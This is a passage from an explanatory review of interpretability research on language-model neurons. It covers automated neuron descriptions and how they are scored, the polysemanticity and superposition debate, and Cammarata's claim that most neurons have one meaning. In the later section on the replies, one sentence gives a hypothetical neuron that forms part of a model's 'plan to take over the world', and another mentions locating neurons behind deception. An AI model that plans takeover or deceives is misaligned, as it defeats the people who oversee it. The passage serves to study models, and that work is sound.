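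To test whether channels match a neuron's behaviour, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each gate channel and write 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the fitting sentences. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of channels passed, compared with 25% for a random baseline. The best alternative method, which matched the neuron's weights with features from a sparse autoencoder, reached 49%. The pass rate for channels was only about 50% in Llama's layers 4 and 8, while in Gemma it stayed between 43% and 47% at every depth tested. Gemma uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output, so the vocabulary may be a reasonable dictionary for its early layers too.

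They then merged the channel descriptions into one description for each pole and compared these with two sets of descriptions based on activations. The first was a published set written from top-activating examples and refined by automatic scoring. A language model wrote the second from 20 top examples plus the tokens from the ordinary vocabulary projection. For 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model read an activating text and two descriptions and chose the better explanation. It judged each pair once in each order, and a disagreement between the two judgments counted as a tie.

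On examples ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the ROTATE descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the published set. On the top 100 examples, they did about as well as the other competing set. The paper's headline claim of two to three times as many wins therefore doesn't hold in every setting. The test also doesn't cover a neuron's ordinary, weak activations, because rank 500 is still close to the top in a corpus of millions of tokens.

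The comparison also mixes weights with text. The algorithm finds the channels without text, but the model that described them was given up to five activating examples for each, as well as the top tokens. The channels can't be checked against the neuron's ordinary projection. In a sample from Gemma, the median top token of a channel ranked 122,302nd out of 256,000 in that projection, about where a random token would be. The evidence that a channel belongs to its neuron comes from the behavioural tests, which require running text.

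### First-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Researchers can trace a first-layer neuron's input back to the tokens, because only one attention layer comes before it. Gibson (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

An attention layer has several parts, called heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions. A head computes a score for each position, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of these values over all positions so that the averaging weights add up to one. That sum depends on the whole text, so it can't be computed from the model's weights alone. Gibson found six heads in the first layer that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens are present. For these heads, the sum varies fairly little from text to text, so a researcher can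 measure it once, on a single "calibration text", and then treat it as a constant.

With that constant in place, the six heads' effect on a neuron's input reading is approximately a sum over the tokens so far:

reading from context ≈ Σ p_i × c(t_i)

Here p_i depends only on the position, and c(t) is a fixed contribution for each token t, which Gibson could calculate for the entire vocabulary. Gibson counted a neuron as context-sensitive if its 20th-largest token contribution was above a threshold. Hundreds of neurons met this criterion, and most had an evident topic, such as astronomy, religion, programming or role-playing games.

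One neuron separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest contributions come from tokens such as "favour", "centre", "behaviour", "whilst" and "BBC", and its lowest from "favor", "center", "mom", "gotten" and "Texas". Each token is weak evidence, and the neuron's reading adds it up over the passage. The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so a search for top examples in that text would have missed it. (Gibson numbers it 704 in one place and 300 in another.)

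Gibson compared the approximation with the six heads' real contributions on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and about 14% of the variance remained unexplained. The approximation was too low on the Bible, where very common words such as "the" and "of" appear at unusual rates. The method doesn't extend easily to current models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, whereas Llama and most of its contemporaries rotate the vectors inside each attention head by an amount that depends on position. This makes position and content much harder to separate. The method would be even harder to apply to deeper layers, because their input has already passed through other MLP layers.

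### What needs real text

A neuron's activation depends on the stream as well as the weights, so the weights alone can't show how often the neuron is active, or on which real text. Its input weights may match a clear concept, but in a combination that almost never occurs in the stream. Gibson's token contributions likewise give the effect of "whilst" on a neuron but not how often people write the word. Even the usual sign of an activation can differ from what the weights suggest, as it did for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B.

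Sometimes a neuron's weights don't seem to fit the text that activates it. Gerstner and Schütze describe another OLMo-7B neuron whose gate weights match words like "officials" and "investigators". Its linear input weights match "reportedly" and "allegedly", and its output weights match "police" and "authorities". From the weights alone, it looks like a neuron for crime reporting, but it was active on the word "Philippines", and the researchers couldn't explain why.

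## How accurate are machine-written descriptions of neurons?

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had an expert describe 100 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by hand, which took about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 14 years to describe all 458,752 neurons. Language models can write descriptions much faster, but nobody could check them all by eye, so researchers also need an automatic way to measure their accuracy.

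### Explain, simulate and score

The standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The team, then at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers of 6,400 plain neurons. The method has three steps:

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads some of the neuron's top-activating examples, with the activation next to each token, and writes a short description.
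2. Simulate: a separate GPT-4 call receives the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Score: the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the examples were the five with the highest activations among 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the test text was ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The simulator's prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each number. If it gives 7 and 9 a probability of 50% each, the prediction is 8.

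Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the word 'stop'". On a five-word text, counting each word as one token, the activations might be:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 0 | 0 |
| don't | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 8 |
| the | 2 | 0 |
| music | 0 | 2 |

The averages are 2.4 and 2. With a for the real activations, s for the predicted ones and a bar for an average, the score is

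Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²) = 48 / √(57.2 × 48) ≈ 0.92

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so halving every one would leave the score at 0.92.

The description is too broad, but we can't tell that from this text. If we add five tokens of unrelated text, on which the real and predicted activations are all zero, the score over all ten tokens rises slightly, to 0.93. If we instead add "The bus stop was closed", where the neuron is inactive but the simulator predicts 8 on "stop", the score falls to 0.60.

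Correlation also doesn't measure how much the errors matter to the model. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out in their class notes. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

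The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. Calculating it takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### The 2023 results

Most scores were low. Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151, and the most common score in most layers was close to zero. OpenAI's announcement reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Huang and colleagues put the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6%. These neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI considered most of them not very interesting. Scores also fell when OpenAI described neurons in larger models.

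A low score could result from a poor explainer, a poor simulator, or a neuron that has no short description. GPT-4's descriptions clearly accounted for some of the low scores, because people wrote better ones and stronger explainers did better on average. The format of the examples mattered less. Lee and colleagues replaced the long lists of tokens and activations with plain text followed by the most activating tokens. On random neurons, this raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but with GPT-4 the two formats were nearly equal, at 0.121 and 0.124.

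Evidence also suggests that the neurons themselves were hard to describe. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions (weighted mixtures of its neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. These directions scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so GPT-4 could describe and simulate some things in that layer quite well. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so these directions may not be the ones that matter most in the model.

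These figures all apply to a small model with ungated neurons and to the 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how well a current model could describe the neurons of another current model.

### Testing the most confident descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. Their observational test checked whether a neuron is active when text fits its description, and only then. For each description, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the description.

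| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of fitting text that activates the neuron | 0.64 |
| Recall | Share of activating text that fits the description | 0.50 |
| F1 | The two combined, averaged over descriptions | 0.56 |

(Precision and recall have the opposite meanings in sparse probing, where the neuron predicts the feature.)

On average, a neuron was inactive on 36% of the text that fit its description, and half of the text that did activate it didn't fit. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

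The descriptions did contain real information, because the F1 score was zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons. The test is also fairly strict, since it counts any activation above zero. Still, the original scores did not predict these errors. Their correlation with F1 across the 300 descriptions was −0.1, though this is partly to be expected because all the original scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

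Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in the test text, which consists of top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top-activating excerpts are unlikely to contain "2001". If one random excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In Huang and colleagues' test, about half of the examples that fit the description would contain "2001".

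Their causal test checked whether the model uses the neuron to represent the described concept. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. The researchers would run it again with the neuron set to its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of the descriptions. They usually replaced the activations of many neurons at once. In most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions for a concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on the relevant tokens had much more effect. The layers did contain information about these concepts, but the descriptions were little help in finding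 it. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer.

The causal result matters to anyone who wants to use descriptions to edit a model. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong, because they cover only what activates a neuron, as OpenAI had already acknowledged. For instance, a neuron that is active on full stops could be promoting a capital letter or counting sentences, and even a perfect description of its inputs wouldn't show which.

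### Better descriptions

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, described both poles of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their main change was to generate 25 candidate descriptions for each pole and keep the one with the highest score. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, for example, one of five sample candidates was "word fragments" such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86, while the other four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions like the best ones, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator. The project cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

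Their main baseline was the human expert, one of the paper's authors. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert could revise descriptions to raise their scores, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automatic ones. When the researchers switched to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, so the claim that they match an expert's on this kind of test seems reasonable.

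A single description will still be incomplete for a polysemantic neuron, so *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that produces five. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five clusters of similar text, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. Because the excerpts are 512 tokens long and are ranked by average activation, PRISM could easily miss a neuron's strong response to one rare word.

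Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description and compared the neuron's activations on them with those on 1,000 random texts. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one does, so 0.5 is chance. The baselines were the 2023 descriptions for GPT-2 XL and, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a method called Output-Centric:

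| Model | Baseline | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The paper emphasises the best-of-five figures, but the baselines had only one description per neuron. With these numbers of texts, the best of five irrelevant descriptions would score about 0.61 by luck, if the ten texts behaved like random ones. The best-of-five score for GPT-2 XL is well above that, and PRISM's five descriptions were on average about as good as the baseline's one, so they probably cover more of what a neuron responds to. In Llama, the average description was barely better than chance.

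*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also produces several descriptions, but it starts from one broad description of the top examples, written by a language-model agent. A second agent breaks that description into separate conditions. The system groups similar conditions, and a third agent rewrites the description for each group over about five rounds, using the description's score as feedback.

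Compared with the same system without the rewriting step, rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In layer 10 of Llama, for example, the correlation rose from 0.334 to 0.390. This comparison shows that feedback helps, which is not very surprising because the feedback is the same measure as the final score. It doesn't show whether splitting the draft helps. NeuronScope found about five groups per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other models. These numbers depend on how finely the system divides the conditions, so they can't replace the 2026 audits that count neurons with one main job.

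### Why scores from different papers can't be compared

It is tempting to read the rise from 0.151 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024 as a fourfold improvement. But the tests were different in almost every respect:

| Work | Test text | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 5 top excerpts and 5 random ones | Correlation, with GPT-4 as simulator |
| Choi and colleagues | 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones | Correlation, with a fine-tuned simulator |
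| Kopf and colleagues | 10 texts written to fit and 1,000 random ones | AUC, with no simulator |
| Liu and colleagues | New text for each group of conditions | Correlation |

Changing only the simulator can change the score substantially. Transluce's descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another. The source of the text also matters. Bills and colleagues used the model's training data, while Choi and colleagues mixed web text with conversations between people and chatbots.

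The share of high activations in the test set may matter even more. Suppose that a description correctly predicts 80% of the tokens on which a neuron is active, but also wrongly predicts activity on 2% of the other tokens. If we count each token only as active or inactive, the same description gets very different scores:

| Share of test tokens on which the neuron is active | Correlation | Share of predicted activity that is correct |
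|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.47 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 4% |

If a description wrongly predicts that a neuron is active on 2% of tokens, the errors hardly matter in a test set made up mostly of the neuron's top examples. In ordinary text, where the neuron is rarely active, the same error rate would make nearly all of the predicted activity wrong. A good description therefore has to predict both where a neuron is active and where it is inactive, on text that the explainer wasn't given.

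The most informative test text nearly matches the description but does not activate the neuron, like "stop" in "bus stop". Such near misses are hard to collect, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that random text seldom contains them, which makes it a weak test of precision. A language model can write test sentences instead, but it may overlook some relevant cases, for example by writing "stop" after "don't" but never after "won't".

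Choi and colleagues ran into this problem when using their descriptions to investigate Llama's mistakes. Some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated text. They concluded that descriptions need a score based on precision, especially for steering, where a researcher forces a neuron's activation up or down and needs to know which related contexts the description doesn't apply to.

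## Does a neuron stand for one thing?

A description of a neuron can fail because the describer is weak, or because the neuron has no single meaning to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a standard for having a single meaning. A neuron stands for "blue", for example, if its activation is large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if changing the activation moves the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. The review still takes the view, common since 2022, that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. Cammarata had argued a month earlier that most neurons in large models do have one central concept, and that researchers, himself included, had failed to recognise it.

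### Why one neuron might do several unrelated jobs

The argument for polysemantic neurons is that text refers to far more things than an MLP layer has neurons. One MLP layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so if each feature needed its own neuron, the layer would have to leave most features out. Combinations of neurons can represent more features. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so using pairs gains nothing there, but 14,336 neurons form about 103 million pairs.

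The next premise is that features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from nearly all text. If two features each occur on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, they occur together on only one token in 100 million. A neuron that represents both will therefore almost never have to represent them at the same time.

Finally, the network must be able to work despite the remaining ambiguity. In the example, neuron 1 alone can't distinguish "cat" from "chair", but the activity of neuron 2 can. Mistakes happen only when features occur together. "Chair" and "bread" together activate all three neurons, as if "cat" were present too. If such combinations are rare, the errors do little harm, and the network benefits from representing more features. Gurnee and colleagues seem to have found a real case of this in three neurons that together picked out "social security", although each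 was active on many other sequences.

If all of this holds, training should produce neurons that each represent features with nothing in common except that they seldom occur together.

The first premise is hard to check because there is no agreed definition of a feature, so nobody can count them. Models also have many layers, and the largest have millions of neurons. The last premise depends on how heavily interference and activity are each penalized. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under its model of sparse underlying variables, the best code gives each neuron one variable if activations can't be negative and activity carries an energy penalty. Training may not reach that optimum, and the result doesn't apply directly to gated neurons because their activations can be negative.

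### The evidence against single meanings

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported the result that persuaded many researchers. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, rewriting the layer's activations as more than 4,000 features. A person scored neurons and features on a rubric without knowing which was which, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Samples of the features' activations had a median score of 12, meaning the rater had a confident and specific hypothesis that also fitted the tokens the feature promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

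The difference is large, and the blinding makes it hard to dismiss as bias. But a score of zero means that one careful reader saw no pattern, and the reader may have missed one. The model was also tiny, while Cammarata's claim is about large models.

SAE features later turned out to be less clean than they had seemed. According to *God Help Us*, a feature that researchers had interpreted as "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection. Different teams also got different results when they extracted features from the same model. These findings weaken the idea that neurons mix concepts together and SAE features are the underlying concepts, though they don't make the neurons any easier to interpret.

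*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a model designed to keep only a few neurons active at a time with an ordinary dense model of similar quality. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the top-activating text, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It got 86.6% right for the sparse model. The paper reports this as 43% better than for the dense model, which puts the dense model at about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The neurons in the sparse model had roles such as "loud sounds" and "the moral lesson at the end of a story". Architecture therefore substantially affects how well short descriptions work, although the dense model's low score could be partly due to poor descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

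*DUNE* (2026) introduces a method for splitting a neuron into more specific subunits, and gives three examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model:

| Neuron | What activates it | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | Web styling code and conversational prose | 0.64 |
| 331 | Passages on chemistry, biology and software | 0.79 |
| 543 | Mathematical notation and everyday prose | 0.93 |

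The subunits were narrower, covering topics such as web styling, music releases, cell biology and sports scores. The automatic description of neuron 543, one of the three examples, scored 0.93 even though the neuron responds to two very different kinds of text. A description can evidently score well on an automatic test when the neuron doesn't have one meaning. Three examples are too few to show how common such neurons are.

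Other counts also suggest that many neurons don't have one obvious job. Geva and colleagues' annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A census of the 3,072 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small named 27 and left about 3,040 entangled, though GPT-2 small is old and has only 124 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Superposition is a further claim

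Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, notes in a glossary quoted in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that even if all these neurons are polysemantic, superposition need not be the reason. There might be no more features than neurons, but the features might point in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

The post lists two further ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. One is a non-linear representation, in which a feature isn't a direction. For example, a neuron could signal one thing with activations around 2 and another with activations around 6. The other is a compositional representation without features. For example, three neurons could store a number from 0 to 7 in binary. The middle neuron would be active for 2, 3, 6 and 7, which looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the code.

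The distinction also limits what we can conclude about MLP neurons from evidence elsewhere in a model. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, every token had its own vector, the vectors overlapped, and the overlap shrank in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. This is good evidence for superposition in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A model could represent tokens with overlapping vectors there and still have MLP neurons with one meaning each.

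The argument for superposition may also be circular. The small synthetic networks used to argue for it needed some connection to real networks, and a passage quoted in the same post describes the polysemantic neurons observed in real networks as the "best validation" available. If researchers misread those neurons, the synthetic networks lose much of that support. Cammarata now thinks this is roughly what happened.

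### Cammarata's case

Cammarata helped establish the view he disputes in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026). He co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that presented an image neuron active for cats and cars, and he started the OpenAI project that described the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion and that it would spend part of the new money on the next version of its main product. Goodfire would benefit if people believed that neurons are readable, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the claim.

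Cammarata agrees that a neuron may respond to several kinds of text, but disagrees about why. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata lists five possible reasons for calling a neuron polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations made with those tools, a network that learned poorly, recursive generalization, and superposition. He thinks the first two, which are failures of the researcher, account for much of the evidence, and that recursive generalization accounts for most of the rest.

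He uses "recursive generalization" to mean that a neuron starts with one job and picks up related ones during training, each building on an earlier one. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain them but means the same as "diy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, because they would miss "diy", which connects the two.

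Superposition and recursive generalization are nearly opposite explanations for why one neuron responds to several things. In superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, while in recursive generalization, things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata says he helped propose both explanations, and that he and most of the field backed the wrong one.

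The cat-and-car neuron, unit 4e:55 of Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, is his main example of a bad explanation. He looked again at the images that activate it, asked what single thing they might show, and saw a V shape in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

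He found a similar case in a language model. One neuron was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits. At the start of a Base64 string, for instance, "pro" becomes "cHJv". When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also turned up "pr". A reader would miss this connection. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how often "pr" appears in encoded addresses that leave the neuron inactive, because "pr" is common in web addresses ("product", "profile", "private").

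Cammarata also reports audits of whole models. He calls the one of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, preliminary:

| Model | What he counted | One main job | Two related jobs | Not yet understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | about 90% | about 7% | about 2–4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | about 70% | not reported | not reported |

He says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar, and that the results extend to models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One very narrow neuron tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and he says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common. If he is right about larger models, the first premise of the superposition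 argument is somewhat weaker, because a large model has enough neurons for even quite obscure concepts to have one each.

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, followed the essay with *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, a paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Because the paper comes from the same company, it can add detail to the claim but isn't an independent check on it.

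### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Many accounts of the essay compare the new figures with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that Cammarata's team interpreted in 2023. Mowshowitz, who otherwise thinks well of the work, warns that the figures aren't directly comparable.

The 2023 figure is the share of neurons that passed a prediction test. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the machine-written descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%), which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.71 between predicted and real activations. The new figures are shares of neurons judged to have one main job. A neuron could easily have an obvious main job and still fail the 2023 test, for example because its description predicted activity in too many places.

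The 90% also comes from a different model, and it is based on counting the two sides of each neuron, its poles, separately. A neuron that responds to legal text at its positive pole and to recipes at its negative pole therefore counts as two successes, although it would be polysemantic by the ordinary definition. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on whether the failures fall on the same neurons. The figure doesn't show how many of those neurons have related jobs at both poles. Counting poles separately makes sense for gated neurons, where the sign changes what the neuron does, but it gives a higher number than counting whole neurons would.

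The fairest comparison is between the 1.7% and the 70%, which at least describe the same model. To compare them properly, researchers could score the new descriptions of those 500 neurons with the 2023 test. Sampling error is small, since the 95% margin around 70% is about four percentage points with 500 neurons. The larger uncertainty is in how the auditors decided what counts as one job.

### The replies

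Nanda's main objection is about that decision. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The essay's wording partly supports him. It describes the 90% as poles with one main job, "often with small related offshoots". Cammarata also proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network presumably groups them because it treats them as similar. Such a neuron fails the standard set by the "blue" neuron, which is near zero on everything else. The dispute is therefore partly about words, and the two could classify a neuron differently from the same list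 of activating text. The rest of the dispute is about whether the things one neuron responds to are related or arbitrary.

Chains of associations make that question harder to answer. "Iy" is linked to "diy" by spelling, and "diy" is linked to "do it yourself" by meaning. If each link may be of a different kind, a resourceful reader can connect almost anything to anything else. For instance, people own both cats and cars, and both are said to purr. Those are bad readings, but looking at the top images isn't enough to show why they are worse than "V shape".

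Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they understand all of it. The example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Describing it as a detector of pointed objects could be correct and still not reveal its role in the plan.

Small gaps also add up. A model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B has about 917,500 poles, so leaving 2% to 4% unexplained would mean 18,000 to 37,000 unexplained poles. If a behaviour depended on 20 poles, and each had an independent 97% chance of being understood, researchers would have only a 54% chance of understanding all 20. Cammarata would probably reject the assumption of independence. He compares a network to a crossword, where each solved entry constrains the ones around it, and argues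 that mapping an entire model may therefore be easier than finding the few neurons behind something like deception. His strongest conclusion, which he calls "highly speculative", is that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

He revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is more careful than claiming that the neuron detects V shapes instead of cats and cars. It also brings him somewhat closer to Nanda on this example, but it doesn't change what counts as one meaning in the audits.

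An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the essay but accepts that Cammarata may be wrong about the neurons, or only about what follows from them. The academics Head Topics quotes stress that the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

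### Different meanings at different strengths

A neuron can also have one meaning at high activations and others lower down. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) describes neurons in which different concepts occupy different ranges of activation. A made-up neuron of this kind might behave as follows:

| Activation | Text |
|---|---|
| above 7 | Court judgments |
| 4 to 6 | Football reports |
| 1 to 3 | Many kinds of text |

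If we looked only at the neuron's strongest examples, we would label it a neuron for court judgments, but if we sampled its whole range of activations, we would find two functions and a lot of noise.

Cammarata's claim partly allows for this. In Mowshowitz's summary, most neurons have a central concept with perhaps small offshoots and "some use of low-level activations". If the middle range had contained contracts and letters from lawyers, the neuron could have one meaning that it signals by degrees, with court judgments as the extreme. Football reports are harder to reconcile with a single meaning. If the later layers treat an activation of 5 as a sign of football and an activation of 8 as a sign of a court, the neuron carries two meanings, even though it uses only one number and one direction. This would also be an example of the non-linear representation that the Alignment Forum post distinguishes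 from superposition.

### Did the reader supply the meaning?

Looking at more examples might not settle the dispute, because people see patterns even in unrelated examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences, and a language model told to look for a common theme may find one far more often. A unifying description therefore needs to predict something its author hadn't already seen.

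For the cat-and-car neuron, the most useful images are those that separate the competing descriptions:

| | V shape | No V shape |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | Cat's face; car seen at an angle | Cat curled up; car seen from the side |
| Something else | Fox's face; corner of a pool table | Snail's shell |

If the neuron detects V shapes, it should be active in the whole left-hand column. If it detects cats and cars and the V is a coincidence, it should be active in the whole top row. Its responses to pool tables and bullet trains support the V shape explanation, strongly if Cammarata chose those images before measuring the neuron on them, but much less if he found them by searching for whatever activated it. The top right-hand cell tests his revised explanation, because a strong response to curled-up cats would mean that the neuron does detect cats as such and that "V shape" is an incomplete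 description.

Text allows a stricter version of the same test. Researchers could sort a neuron's activating text into groups, hide one group, and have someone describe what the remaining groups have in common. If the description predicts the hidden group, and also predicts that the neuron stays inactive on near misses, it captured something about the neuron. If it fits only the groups the writer saw, the connection probably came from the writer, not the neuron. A plain list of the visible groups is a good baseline for comparison because it can't predict the hidden group.

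The "pr" neuron might well pass, because someone who had seen only the English text could predict activity on encoded "pr" words if they thought to try. The "iy" neuron would do less well, because with "diy" hidden, nobody would predict "do it yourself" from "iy".

Auditors' standards need a test of their own. One way is to build fake neurons by combining text that activates one neuron with text that activates an unrelated one, and to slip these into the audit. Let f be the share of fakes for which the auditors report one main job, and p the true share of neurons that have one. If the auditors never miss a real one, and fakes are as hard to see through as real neurons with unrelated jobs, then

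reported share = p + (1 − p) × f

so p = (reported share − f) / (1 − f). The effect on the two audits would be:

| Fakes reported as having one job | True share if the audit reports 90% | True share if the audit reports 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 70% |
| 14% | 88% | 65% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 67% | 0% |

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B would hold even if the auditor were fairly easy to fool, but his estimate for GPT-2 XL would not. The claim that the older model was also mostly clean therefore depends much more on how strict the auditing was.

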